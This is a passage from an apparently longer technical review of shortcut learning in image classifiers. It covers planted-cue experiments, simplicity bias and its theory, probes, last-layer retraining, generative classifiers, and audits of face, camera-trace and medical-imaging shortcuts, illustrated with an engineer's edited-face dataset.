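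Almost any mark can serve as the planted cue. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes tinting each training picture a colour specific to its class, then testing on untinted pictures. Other researchers have used white squares, handwritten digits, and coloured patches in pictures of skin lesions.

### What the design can establish

Suppose the engineer collects 1,000 unedited photographs, half of which show people without a left eye. She adds a small grey square to the corner of 95% of the "missing" photographs and 5% of the "complete" ones. A network that detects only the square scores 95% on new photographs marked the same way. If she leaves the square out, this network returns "complete" every time and scores 50%. If she swaps the two percentages, it scores 5%. A network that detects only eyes gets the same score in all three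 tests. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) test classifiers under both changes, which they call suppression and conflict, in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*.

Conflict is a more sensitive test than removal when a network relies on the square only some of the time. For example, a network might use the eye in clear photographs, but the square in the 20% that are too dark to show an eye. Removing the square lowers its accuracy on the dark photographs from 95% to 50%, which lowers overall accuracy by 9 points. Creating a conflict by swapping the percentages lowers accuracy on the dark photographs to 5%, which lowers overall accuracy by 18 points.

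Removing a cue can also lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. If every training picture had a tint, an untinted picture is unfamiliar whether or not the network used the tint to classify. A better comparison uses a second network, trained on pictures with the same cues assigned at random. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, do this with small digits blended into the corner of each picture. Both networks are trained on pictures with digits, but the digits predict the label for only one of them. Everything else is the same, so if the two accuracies differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the link between digit and label must be the cause. Ordinary photographs rarely allow such a firm conclusion, because a change of background usually comes with many other changes.

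But experiments with a planted cue can't show how common shortcuts are. That depends on how often training data contain a usable cue and how often networks rely on one when it is there. An experimenter who plants a cue guarantees that one exists, and usually picks one that is easy to detect, so the results don't show how often the data people collect contain such cues.

### Why the easier feature tends to win

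Networks can rely on an easy cue instead of the relevant feature even when the cue predicts the label no better, or worse. This is more surprising than their use of a cue that predicts the label better, since training rewards accuracy.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks that were standard at the time, on pictures in which they could set an object's shape, texture and colour independently. When shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks carried much clearer information about colour than about shape. When shape was paired with texture instead, they carried clearer information about shape. Untrained networks showed the same order, with colour clearest, then shape, then texture. A network with random weights already passes some properties of a picture to its later layers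 more clearly than others, and training then builds on the properties that are easiest to pick up.

In a further experiment, the researchers made the difficult feature more reliable than the easy one. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was a weighted sum of 16 of them, and the difficult feature was a non-linear combination of the other 16. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easy one. The network had only 256 training examples, and more data might have changed how much it relied on each feature. Still, the result shows that training doesn't always select the most predictive feature. Researchers call this tendency to learn easily computed rules simplicity bias.

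Part of the explanation lies in how training adjusts a network. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe the usual account. Early in training, the network fits most examples by means of the cue. Its error on those examples becomes small, and they then have little influence on further changes. With the loss function that most two-label classifiers use, the influence of an example is proportional to

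$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}$$

where the margin $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's output favours the correct label. An untrained network has a margin near 0, so each example has an influence of 0.5. Once the cue has raised the margin to 4, the influence is 0.018, about a twenty-eighth as much. The eye may still be perfectly visible in those photographs, but there is now very little error left for an eye detector to reduce. Only the few photographs in which the cue is wrong still have a large influence, and a big network can simply memorise them.

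### A proof for one simple task

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that something like this happens in a small network trained from random weights. Their task is exclusive-or, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A face version could use pictures showing no eyes, a left eye, a right eye or both, all equally common, with the label recording whether exactly one eye is present. Checking for only one of the eyes gives no information about the label, so a network has to combine the two checks. The planted cue could be a square in the corner, which is informative on its own.

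In the mathematical version, each input $x$ is a string of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The first two stand for the eyes, and the label is $y = -x_1x_2$. The third, $x_3$, is the cue, which agrees with the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples. The rest are random noise. A small $\lambda$ means that the cue is rarely wrong. (For the blur in the engineer's original photographs, $\lambda$ would be 0.02.) The network has $p$ neurons and computes

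$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by an output weight $a_j$. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted label. Each small training step uses a fresh batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how much of each neuron's weight lies on the cue and how much on the signal, which is the combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that helps to solve XOR.

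In a very short first phase of training, each neuron's cue weight comes to have the same sign as its output weight $a$. This happens because each step changes the cue weight, to a first approximation, by an amount proportional to $a(\tfrac{1}{2}-\lambda)$, and $\lambda$ is below one half. Neurons that push the answer toward "yes" therefore come to respond when the square is present, and neurons that push it toward "no" come to respond when the square is absent.

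The cue weight then grows exponentially. The signal can grow at a similar proportional rate, but it starts out smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms, which is 100 for an input of 10,000 numbers. Nothing suppresses the signal yet, but by the end of this phase, the network's output on a typical input depends entirely on the cue.

The last phase takes up most of the training, and this is where the cue starts to hold the signal back. The cue weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ now changes at each step $t$ roughly according to

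$$w_{\text{sp}}^{(t+1)} - w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)} \asymp \eta\, w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\left(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma^{(t)})\right), \qquad \psi(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the cue provides. As the margin rises, $\psi$ approaches 1, the bracket shrinks and the cue weight grows more slowly. But the main term in the bound on the signal's growth contains the factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, which is already 0.05 at a margin of 3. So every increase in the cue's margin makes the signal harder to learn.

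As $d$ grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue is right and to 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when there are enough examples for the same kind of network to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

The proof assumes that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share of exceptions to the cue must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Only the last phase needs this assumption. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the cue's margin eventually reaches a level where the bracket is zero, and the cue stops growing. In simulations with 100 input numbers and a large enough $\lambda$, several neurons picked up the signal after about 500 steps. The network kept the cue, but had split into some neurons that mainly carried the signal and others that mainly carried the cue.

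LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculate how long the signal takes to overtake the cue in a single idealised neuron. The cue settles at a margin of $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of examples in which the cue is wrong, and the signal then grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. If the signal weight starts at 0.01, the signal overtakes the cue after about 13 units of training time when the cue is wrong in 10% of examples, about 35 when it is wrong in 2%, and about 404 when it is wrong in 0.1%. If the cue is never wrong, the growth rate is zero and the signal never overtakes it.

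This result is reassuring, but it may not hold for the engineer's network. In the proof, the network gets new examples at every step, including new exceptions to the cue, whereas hers sees the same 20 exceptions to the blur again and again. Real networks also have more layers, and detecting an eye in a photograph is not an XOR problem. But a cue learned early probably still reduces the error that would otherwise drive the network to learn the relevant feature.

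Li, Gai and Zhang offer a theory that is more favourable to small training batches. In their experiments with coloured pictures of handwritten digits, a network learned colour (the shortcut) quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the bias towards colour, while using smaller batches weakened it. They conclude from their analysis that training on the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut in the long run, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. This seems to conflict with the XOR proof, which also uses batches, but the assumptions differ. Li, Gai and Zhang assume that the network starts with separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar start from random weights, and their main theorem covers a cue with almost no exceptions.

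### Comparing three kinds of network

Some architectures may be more prone to shortcuts than others. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026, presented at AAAI) compares three architectures. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every neuron in its first layer, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information across all of them, usually with a positional encoding that records where each patch was.

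They planted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels whose position depended on the picture's class. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, names the four datasets: two of digits, one of clothing, and CIFAR-10. The square covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, or 1.6%. After training, they tested each network on pictures with and without the square and measured the difference in accuracy.

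All three kinds of network were nearly perfect with the square and much worse without it. On all four datasets, the drop was largest for vision transformers with positional encodings, smaller for multilayer perceptrons and smallest for convolutional networks. The paper shows these drops only in graphs, so it supports this ranking better than an exact comparison. The abstract describes transformers without positional encodings as especially prone to the shortcut, but the results section places them close to convolutional networks. The results section is more plausible, because the square's position was the whole cue and a network without positional encodings has less information about position.

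The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the ranking. Transformers with positional encodings may have done worst because this particular cue suited them. Convolutional filters are good at detecting local patterns such as the engineer's edit traces, so this comparison is not a good reason for her to choose a convolutional network. A test with tinted pictures would be a different comparison again, because a tint has no position.

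Suhail and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and longer training increased reliance on the square. The effect of longer training fits the XOR analysis, because the square always matched the correct label and so no example pushed the network towards the relevant feature. The effect of the learning rate is harder to explain. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports the opposite. Li, Gai and Zhang's result on small batches also suggests the opposite, since small batches and high learning rates both make training noisier. Noise may help only when the data contain some exceptions to the cue, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

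### Probes and what they miss

A network that fails when the square is removed may have learned nothing about eyes, or it may contain information about eyes that has little effect on its output. In the second case, the engineer might be able to repair the network without retraining it from scratch.

Researchers usually investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test what information can be read from it. The engineer would freeze her network, run photographs through it and record the activity of one layer. She would then train the probe to predict from that activity whether a left eye is present. She would need photographs in which the square doesn't predict the eye, because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the square.

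If the probe were right 90% of the time, this would show that the layer contains information about eyes. But the network's output may not depend on that information, because later layers can discard it.

A good probe score may mean little, because a probe can score well even on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A probe on a late layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing, even though the network wasn't using the letters for anything. So the engineer should compare her probe's score with the score for an untrained network of the same design, and then change the eye in the photograph to see whether the output changes.

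A low score isn't conclusive either, because the information may be there in a form that a simple probe can't extract. Hermann and Lampinen checked for this in their experiment with strings of ones and zeros. More complex probes recovered the difficult feature hardly any better than simple ones. Probes could read the feature reliably only when the network was using it, but they could read single input digits with about 80% accuracy even when the feature those digits belonged to was useless. The network had kept some information about the digits, but not the combination that formed the feature.

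With pictures, training a network on one property usually reduced the information about the others below the untrained level, but not to chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape became harder to decode from some layers than before training. These 2020 results come from small networks, but they suggest that there are degrees between losing information and keeping it unused.

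### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson drew a more optimistic conclusion in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They kept a classifier's earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last layer, which usually takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. For the retraining, they used a smaller dataset, balanced so that the cue no longer predicted the label.

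They used this method, called deep feature reweighting, on two datasets widely used in this field. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which usually match the type of bird. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to say whether the person is blond, and gender is the cue because the dataset has very few blond men. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on these datasets, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the network handles worst.

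LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the method assumes the network has learned the relevant feature but gives it too little weight. Their simulations with a fixed share of exceptions support this assumption, since some neurons carried the signal and retraining could give them more weight. In the extreme case their proof covers, there would be almost no signal to reweight.

Last-layer retraining is a kind of probe. It trains a simple classifier on the activity of the second-to-last layer, then uses that classifier as the network's new output. Success shows that the feature could be read from that layer and that the repaired network can use it, but not that the original network used it. If the network was first trained on other photographs, the feature may also have come from that earlier training.

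The balanced data are essential. Li, Kumar and Pathak reran a version for people who don't know the cue, which balances the labels but not the combinations of label and cue. Training from scratch, they got a worst-group accuracy of 31.6% on Waterbirds, no better than the 32.2% from ordinary training. On CelebA, it rose from 50.5% to 68.9%. This procedure is weaker than the one Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, so it doesn't refute their result, but it does show that an engineer who hasn't identified the blur can't count on the same benefit.

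### Which layers encode the cue and which forget the feature

Tsoy and Konstantinov measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained it separately on clean data, where the cue is random, and on skewed data, where the cue predicts the label. Then they built hybrid networks with some blocks trained on clean data and the others on skewed data. All tests used clean pictures.

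In an example with invented numbers, the clean network has an error rate of 5% and the skewed one 45%, so the shortcut adds 40 points. One hybrid keeps the early blocks of the skewed network and trains the later blocks on clean data. If its error rate is 15%, 10 points of damage remain even though the later blocks could learn to use the relevant feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this core feature forgetting by the early blocks. A second hybrid keeps early blocks trained on clean data and trains the later blocks on skewed data. If its error rate is 25%, the skewed early blocks must be responsible for the other 20 points of the original skewed network's error. This is spurious feature encoding, because those blocks made the cue easier for later blocks to use.

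They trained the two networks side by side instead of replacing blocks afterwards, so that every block adapted to its neighbours throughout training and received the same number of examples. The experiments used three datasets (CIFAR-10 with planted digits, Waterbirds and CelebA) and four architectures, including a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, they replaced either 15 in 16 or 127 in 128 of the clean training pictures with versions in which the cue matched the label.

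More than one block contributed to the shortcut. Shallow layers, which are close to the picture, contributed mostly by encoding the cue, while deep layers, close to the output, did so mostly by forgetting the core feature. Where encoding and forgetting happened varied a good deal. In networks that started from ImageNet weights, the dataset and architecture explained 87.0% of the variation in where encoding happened. How often the cue appeared and the choice of training algorithm explained 62.3% of the variation in where forgetting happened. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore doubt that one layer-by-layer remedy will suit every case.

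Forgetting of the relevant feature in deep layers is compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that retraining the last layer can be enough, because the two results use different standards of comparison. Last-layer retraining counts as a success if the network does much better than before. Forgetting is the gap that remains between a repaired network and one trained on clean data from the beginning. If worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 80% after retraining, and a network trained on clean data would have reached 90%, then retraining has worked well and the remaining 10 points are forgetting.

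One of Tsoy and Konstantinov's hybrids closely resembles last-layer retraining. Its first five blocks are skewed, and its sixth, the last layer, was trained on clean data. Any extra error in this hybrid is damage that a new last layer cannot undo. Their finding about deep layers implies that retraining from an earlier layer onward would usually recover more.

So the findings can largely be reconciled. Training with an easy cue typically weakens the relevant feature without erasing it, and weakens it more when exceptions to the cue are rarer. Last-layer retraining works to the extent that the feature has survived in the second-to-last layer. No study has yet applied the original retraining method and the hybrid method to the same networks while varying the share of exceptions.

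### Classifiers that model the whole picture

All the networks described so far are discriminative classifiers, which learn the probability of a label given a picture, $p(y \mid x)$. Such a network can stop improving once it finds any property that separates the labels. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of a picture given its label, and then applies Bayes' rule to find the more probable label. To learn $p(x \mid y)$ well, it has to model everything in the picture, including the eyes, the blur and the nose.

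Li, Kumar and Pathak test whether this reduces reliance on shortcuts. For images, they use diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from an image. To classify a face, such a model would add noise to it and estimate that noise twice, once given the label "missing" and once given the label "complete". The label that gives the smaller error would be the model's answer. For text, they use a language model that predicts each word of a passage given the label.

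They compared these models with ordinary classifiers on five datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon (tissue samples from several hospitals), FMoW (satellite images) and CivilComments (online comments labelled for toxicity). They trained every model from scratch and chose settings without information about the cue. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Familiar" data resemble the training data. "Shifted" data come from a new hospital for Camelyon, the worst-scoring region at a later time for FMoW, and the worst-scoring group for the other three datasets.

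| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, familiar | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative models did best on shifted data every time, but on CelebA they beat the label-balanced version of last-layer retraining by only half a point. On CivilComments, the improvement came with a large loss of accuracy on familiar data.

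Size probably doesn't explain the generative image models' advantage. They had 395 million adjustable numbers, against 26 million in the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Li, Kumar and Pathak compared models of identical size and design, and learning $p(x \mid y)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$ raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4%. Adding a requirement to model the text without the label made no difference, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from learning more about the input.

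They also measured how much examples kept influencing training. In the ordinary text classifier, the influence of examples that fitted the shortcut soon fell almost to zero, as the usual account of simplicity bias predicts. In the generative model, their influence stayed high because such a model can always improve how it models some part of the input.

*Generative vs Discriminative*, a related study of text classification, also finds that the choice of formulation affects shortcut learning. It includes small controlled models matched for capacity, as well as standard pretrained language models, and concludes that neither architecture nor size alone can explain the effect. This supports the view that the training objective matters, but it is not an independent check of the image results.

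Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the advantage also has a limit. They used a simplified setting with one core feature, one cue that matched the label 90% of the time and many noise features. When the core feature was very consistent, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the cue after 16 training examples, while a discriminative method needed thousands to reduce its reliance on the cue. When the core feature was noisier, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and shifted data. They conclude that generative classifiers favour whichever features are most consistent with the label.

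That would not necessarily help the engineer, because in her original photographs blur matches the label slightly more consistently than the visible eye does. A generative classifier would still have to model noses and mouths, which an ordinary classifier could ignore, so it might contain more general information about faces. But Li, Kumar and Pathak tested their models only on the labels they had been trained with, and it is an open question whether such a model could also detect a missing nose. They also say that classifying with diffusion models is still too slow for practical use.

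## Shortcuts found in models trained on ordinary images

When a model is trained on ordinary photographs, nobody knows which cues it has learned, unlike in experiments where researchers plant the cue. Researchers have to guess what the trained model might be using and then test the guess, which they call an audit.

A guess about which cue a model relies on often comes from an attribution map, a picture of how much each region of the input contributed to the model's output. Two tests can check the guess. The first shows the model the suspected cue without the object, such as a lake with no bird on it. If the model still returns "waterbird", the lake is enough to produce that answer. The second hides the object and keeps the rest of the picture. If accuracy stays well above chance, something outside the object predicts the label.

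The engineer could run the second test by covering the left-eye area with the same grey box in every photograph, edited or not. The accuracy of a network that depends on that area should drop to 50%. If the network still sorts 90% of the faces correctly, it must be using something elsewhere in the picture. She could learn less from a drop to 50%, because the box covers the edit blur as well as the eye.

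Audits have other limits. A model may be able to identify an object from a cue alone, yet be little influenced by that cue when the object is also in view. An audit that finds no shortcuts rules out only the cues it tested. Covering part of a picture makes it unfamiliar to the model, which may itself lower accuracy. Accuracy may also stay high because the outline of the cover reveals what is underneath.

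### Lipstick and gender

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, gender is correlated with lipstick, earrings and blond hair. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for finding out which of these a face classifier has learned. The tool builds on Grad-CAM, a common method for making attribution maps, but single maps can mislead. When a gender classifier that relied on lipstick was given six random photographs, the maps did not consistently highlight the mouth.

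FaceX therefore averages the maps over a whole test set, using 19 regions that include accessories such as glasses. In each photograph, a region's score $s$ is the mean value of the map over the pixels in that region:

$$s = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} G(p)$$

where $R$ is the set of pixels in the region, $|R|$ is their number, and $G(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, scaled from 0 to 1. If the lips cover 2,000 pixels and the map's values there add up to 1,400, the lips score 0.7. The average over the test set includes only photographs that contain the region, so earrings don't score low merely because few people wear them.

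Sarridis and colleagues first checked the tool on planted cues. They selected CelebA photographs so that 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not, and the tool ranked the lips first among the regions. In twelve such experiments with different cues, the expected region ranked first six times, and its average rank was 2.25. When earrings were the planted cue for gender, they ranked fifth, and the lips were among the top regions. Sarridis and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use lipstick instead, because it often accompanies earrings and is easier to learn.

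They also trained a gender classifier on CelebA without selecting photographs to strengthen any link. The lips again ranked first, with necklaces third, earrings sixth and hair eighteenth. For a classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced for gender and race, the lips ranked only thirteenth on the same test photographs. So the importance of the lips seems to come from CelebA rather than from gender classification in general. (FairFace did not remove every suspicious cue, since earrings still ranked fourth.)

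This is good evidence that the CelebA classifier responds to the mouth, but weaker evidence that it responds to lipstick, because lips also differ in shape and expression. FaceX shows the highest-scoring image patches to help tell these apart, but a person still has to interpret them. A more direct test would be to add or remove lipstick on a face and see whether the output changes.

### "No beard" and "clean shaven"

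Some face datasets include labels for the absence of a feature, which are a useful comparison for the engineer's "missing". A network usually predicts each label separately, so it can output both "no beard" and "goatee" for the same face. Such contradictions should not occur if it derived all its predictions from a single description of the face, like the state in Vafa and colleagues' definition of a world model. Researchers can check for them on unlabelled photographs, because the check doesn't require knowing the right answers.

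Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning*, made a dataset of 37,565 faces with 22 labels for the area and length of beards, moustaches, sideburns and baldness. Each group of labels includes an option for "information not visible", which the engineer's two labels lack. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the dataset and ran them on 603,910 other photographs. When trained with earlier methods, the networks gave an inconsistent set of labels to 52.35% of the photographs on average.

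That figure combines two different failures. In an incomplete set, every answer in a group is "no", so the face is labeled as neither clean shaven nor bearded, and its beard area as not hidden. An impossible set contains answers that cannot all be true, such as "yes" to both "clean shaven" and "short beard".

| Training method | Incomplete | Impossible | Photographs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from random weights | 331,870 | 1,038 | 55.1% |
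| Standard, from ImageNet weights | 240,761 | 6,001 | 40.9% |
| Focal loss (emphasises difficult examples) | 339,136 | 1,295 | 56.4% |
| BCE-MOON (rebalances "yes" and "no" labels) | 31,512 | 313,044 | 57.1% |

The first three methods produce impossible sets for at most 1% of the photographs. Most of their failures occur because no option in a group reaches the threshold for "yes". The correct answer for most labels is "no", so training favors that output. When Wu and colleagues filled each empty group with its highest-scoring option, the failure rates of these three methods fell to about 2%. It would therefore be misleading to say that face classifiers contradict themselves half the time.

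BCE-MOON is an exception, giving impossible answers for 52% of the photographs. By the usual measure, it was also the most accurate at detecting features that were present, scoring 81.75% on "yes" labels. This fell to 32.95% when inconsistent answers counted as wrong. A network can therefore score well on individual labels while giving combinations of answers that no face could have.

The absence of contradictions would not prove much either, because a network that outputs "no" for every attribute never labels a face as both bearded and clean-shaven. Something similar happened when Wu and colleagues added a penalty for contradictions to the standard method. In a network trained from random weights, impossible sets fell from 1,038 to 117, but incomplete ones rose to 470,806. The penalty helped only when combined with filling the empty groups. When they did both during training and testing,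 starting from ImageNet weights, the failure rate was 0.93%.

In a follow-up, *LogicNet*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to classify whether a set of answers is consistent, partly using deliberately corrupted labels. The face classifier then learned to produce answers that the second network would classify as consistent. Its accuracy on the facial-hair dataset was 71.55%, compared with 48.50% for standard training, when inconsistent answers were counted as wrong and "yes" and "no" labels were given equal weight. But the second network receives only labels. A model can learn that "clean shaven" excludes "goatee" from what the labels mean, without learning anything about how beards look.

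Some of the rules are not strictly logical, either. *LogicNet* treats a CelebA face labelled both "not male" and bearded as inconsistent, although some women have beards. It describes its strong relationships as "impossible in most cases", and a classifier trained to obey such a rule would answer according to what is usually true.

Errors in the labels also cause problems. Wu and colleagues found 235 CelebA photographs marked as showing both a moustache and no beard, although the dataset counts a moustache as a beard. They also reviewed photographs that CelebA did not mark "no beard" and found that many showed no facial hair and 253 did not contain a face. Some of a classifier's errors about absence may therefore reproduce errors in its training data.

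### Traces of cameras and file formats

Unlike lipstick, the slight patterns that cameras and image software leave in the pixels are something people rarely notice. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for these patterns in 47 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained probes to tell from these numbers how the picture had been processed. One task was to identify which of six levels of JPEG compression, which makes picture files smaller by discarding fine detail, had been used. With some encoders trained on pictures and captions, as CLIP was, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for compression, sharpening and resizing. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for the other two.

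Ramos and colleagues also masked the central 95% of each picture, which stopped the encoders from recognising objects. The probes on all the caption-trained encoders still identified the camera's manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

These traces can also affect which images an encoder treats as similar. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching photograph from the other camera among other pictures. An encoder could be nearly perfect when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the match, but drop below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

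Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders register such traces because different subjects tend to come with different processing and camera settings. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network trained to recognise subjects can therefore use the trace of the settings as a shortcut.

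Cramér's V measures the strength of these links, from 0 when two properties are unrelated to 1 when the link is perfect. Between JPEG settings and object classes, V was only 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

So the researchers created the link themselves. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, used it for a chosen share of the class's pictures and gave the rest random settings. Then they trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset, and repeated the experiment with two sizes of vision transformer. Probes could barely identify the JPEG settings when there was no link, but improved as the link grew stronger. Strong links also reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Probes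 became better at identifying resizing and camera manufacturer too, although the researchers hadn't linked either to the classes. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

A similar experiment used three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures from the web, in which the strength of the link between subject and camera settings (V) was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. A stronger link again made the traces interfere more with recognition, although the probe results were less clear.

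The interference is modest in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues classify a test picture by its most similar training pictures, and measure interference as the difference in accuracy between two conditions. If the test picture shows a dog, then in one condition the training pictures of dogs share its JPEG setting and all the others have a different one. In the other condition, the dogs have a different setting and all the others share it. For cameras, they use the paired photographs instead. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, in percent or percentage points.

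| Measure | Guessing | Ordinary training | Altered training pictures | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads JPEG setting | 16.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| Probe reads resizing | 33.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 46.9 |
| Probe reads camera manufacturer | 11.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 18.9 |
| Interference from JPEG setting | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Interference from resizing | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
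| Accuracy on objects | – | 78.2 | 77.3 | 76.5 |

The first remedy is to randomly blur training pictures, change their colours or turn them grey. The second is to add a layer to the finished network and train that layer so that a probe can no longer detect the JPEG setting. This also made the network less sensitive to resizing and to differences between cameras, so it may work even when nobody knows which trace matters.

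### What this means for edited photographs

An interference of 2.7 points, under conditions designed to bring it out, would not explain much of an ordinary classifier's behaviour. But JPEG settings could be much more strongly linked to the labels in the engineer's dataset. If her editing software saved the 500 faces missing an eye at a different setting from the one the camera used for the 500 complete faces, the setting would match the label perfectly. V would then be 1, about twenty times its value in ImageNet.

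Better retouching would not help, because compression affects the whole picture, including the background. Covering the eye with the grey box would reveal the problem, because the network could still sort the faces. If she started from CLIP, the compression trace would probably be easy for the network to use from the beginning.

Putting every photograph through the same software and saving it with the same settings removes the simplest version of the cue, but perhaps not all of it. Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with identical high-quality settings. Probes on these networks still predicted JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy and resizing with 61.6%. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training pictures. If the engineer's software uses a generator to fill in the skin, her edit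 controls should contain generated skin as well.

The trace may also be hard to remove after training. In the ordinary ResNet-50, probes predict the JPEG setting most accurately from the middle layers and less accurately from deeper ones. In the network trained with a strong link, their accuracy keeps rising towards the output. If only the last layer were retrained, it would therefore still receive features in which the trace is prominent.

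### Labels without the object

Earlier audits found that general object classifiers can also work when most of the object is hidden. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident classification. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident with 95% of the image masked, even though people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. These pixels were unaltered, unlike those in adversarial examples. Carter and colleagues regarded them as valid statistical patterns in the benchmark, so a held-out test would not expose the networks' reliance on them.

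In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) ran the opposite test, with cues that people can recognise. They built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, of pictures that show a cue without the object it usually accompanies, and found that the cue alone could be enough to produce the object's label. Graffiti is one such cue, and Stojnić and colleagues mention that it appears with freight cars in ImageNet. These audits tested older networks, so they provide little evidence of how often current models make the same mistakes.

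The problem also occurs in medical imaging. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks trained on complete chest X-rays. The networks did better when the clinically relevant region was covered than when only that region was visible. Some signs of illness may lie outside the region, and the outline of a mask can also carry information, so shortcuts need not explain all of this performance. Still, the result shows that a good score on complete X-rays is poor evidence that a network depends on the region a doctor would examine. Results on photographs of the back of the eye were closer to those expected of an unbiased model.

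### The dispute over texture

One of the best-known claims about shortcuts is that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues based it on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that these pictures were not a fair test. Along with texture, the pictures took colour and pieces of outline from the second object. The texture also covered the background, so more of the picture supported the texture answer. The people compared with the networks chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

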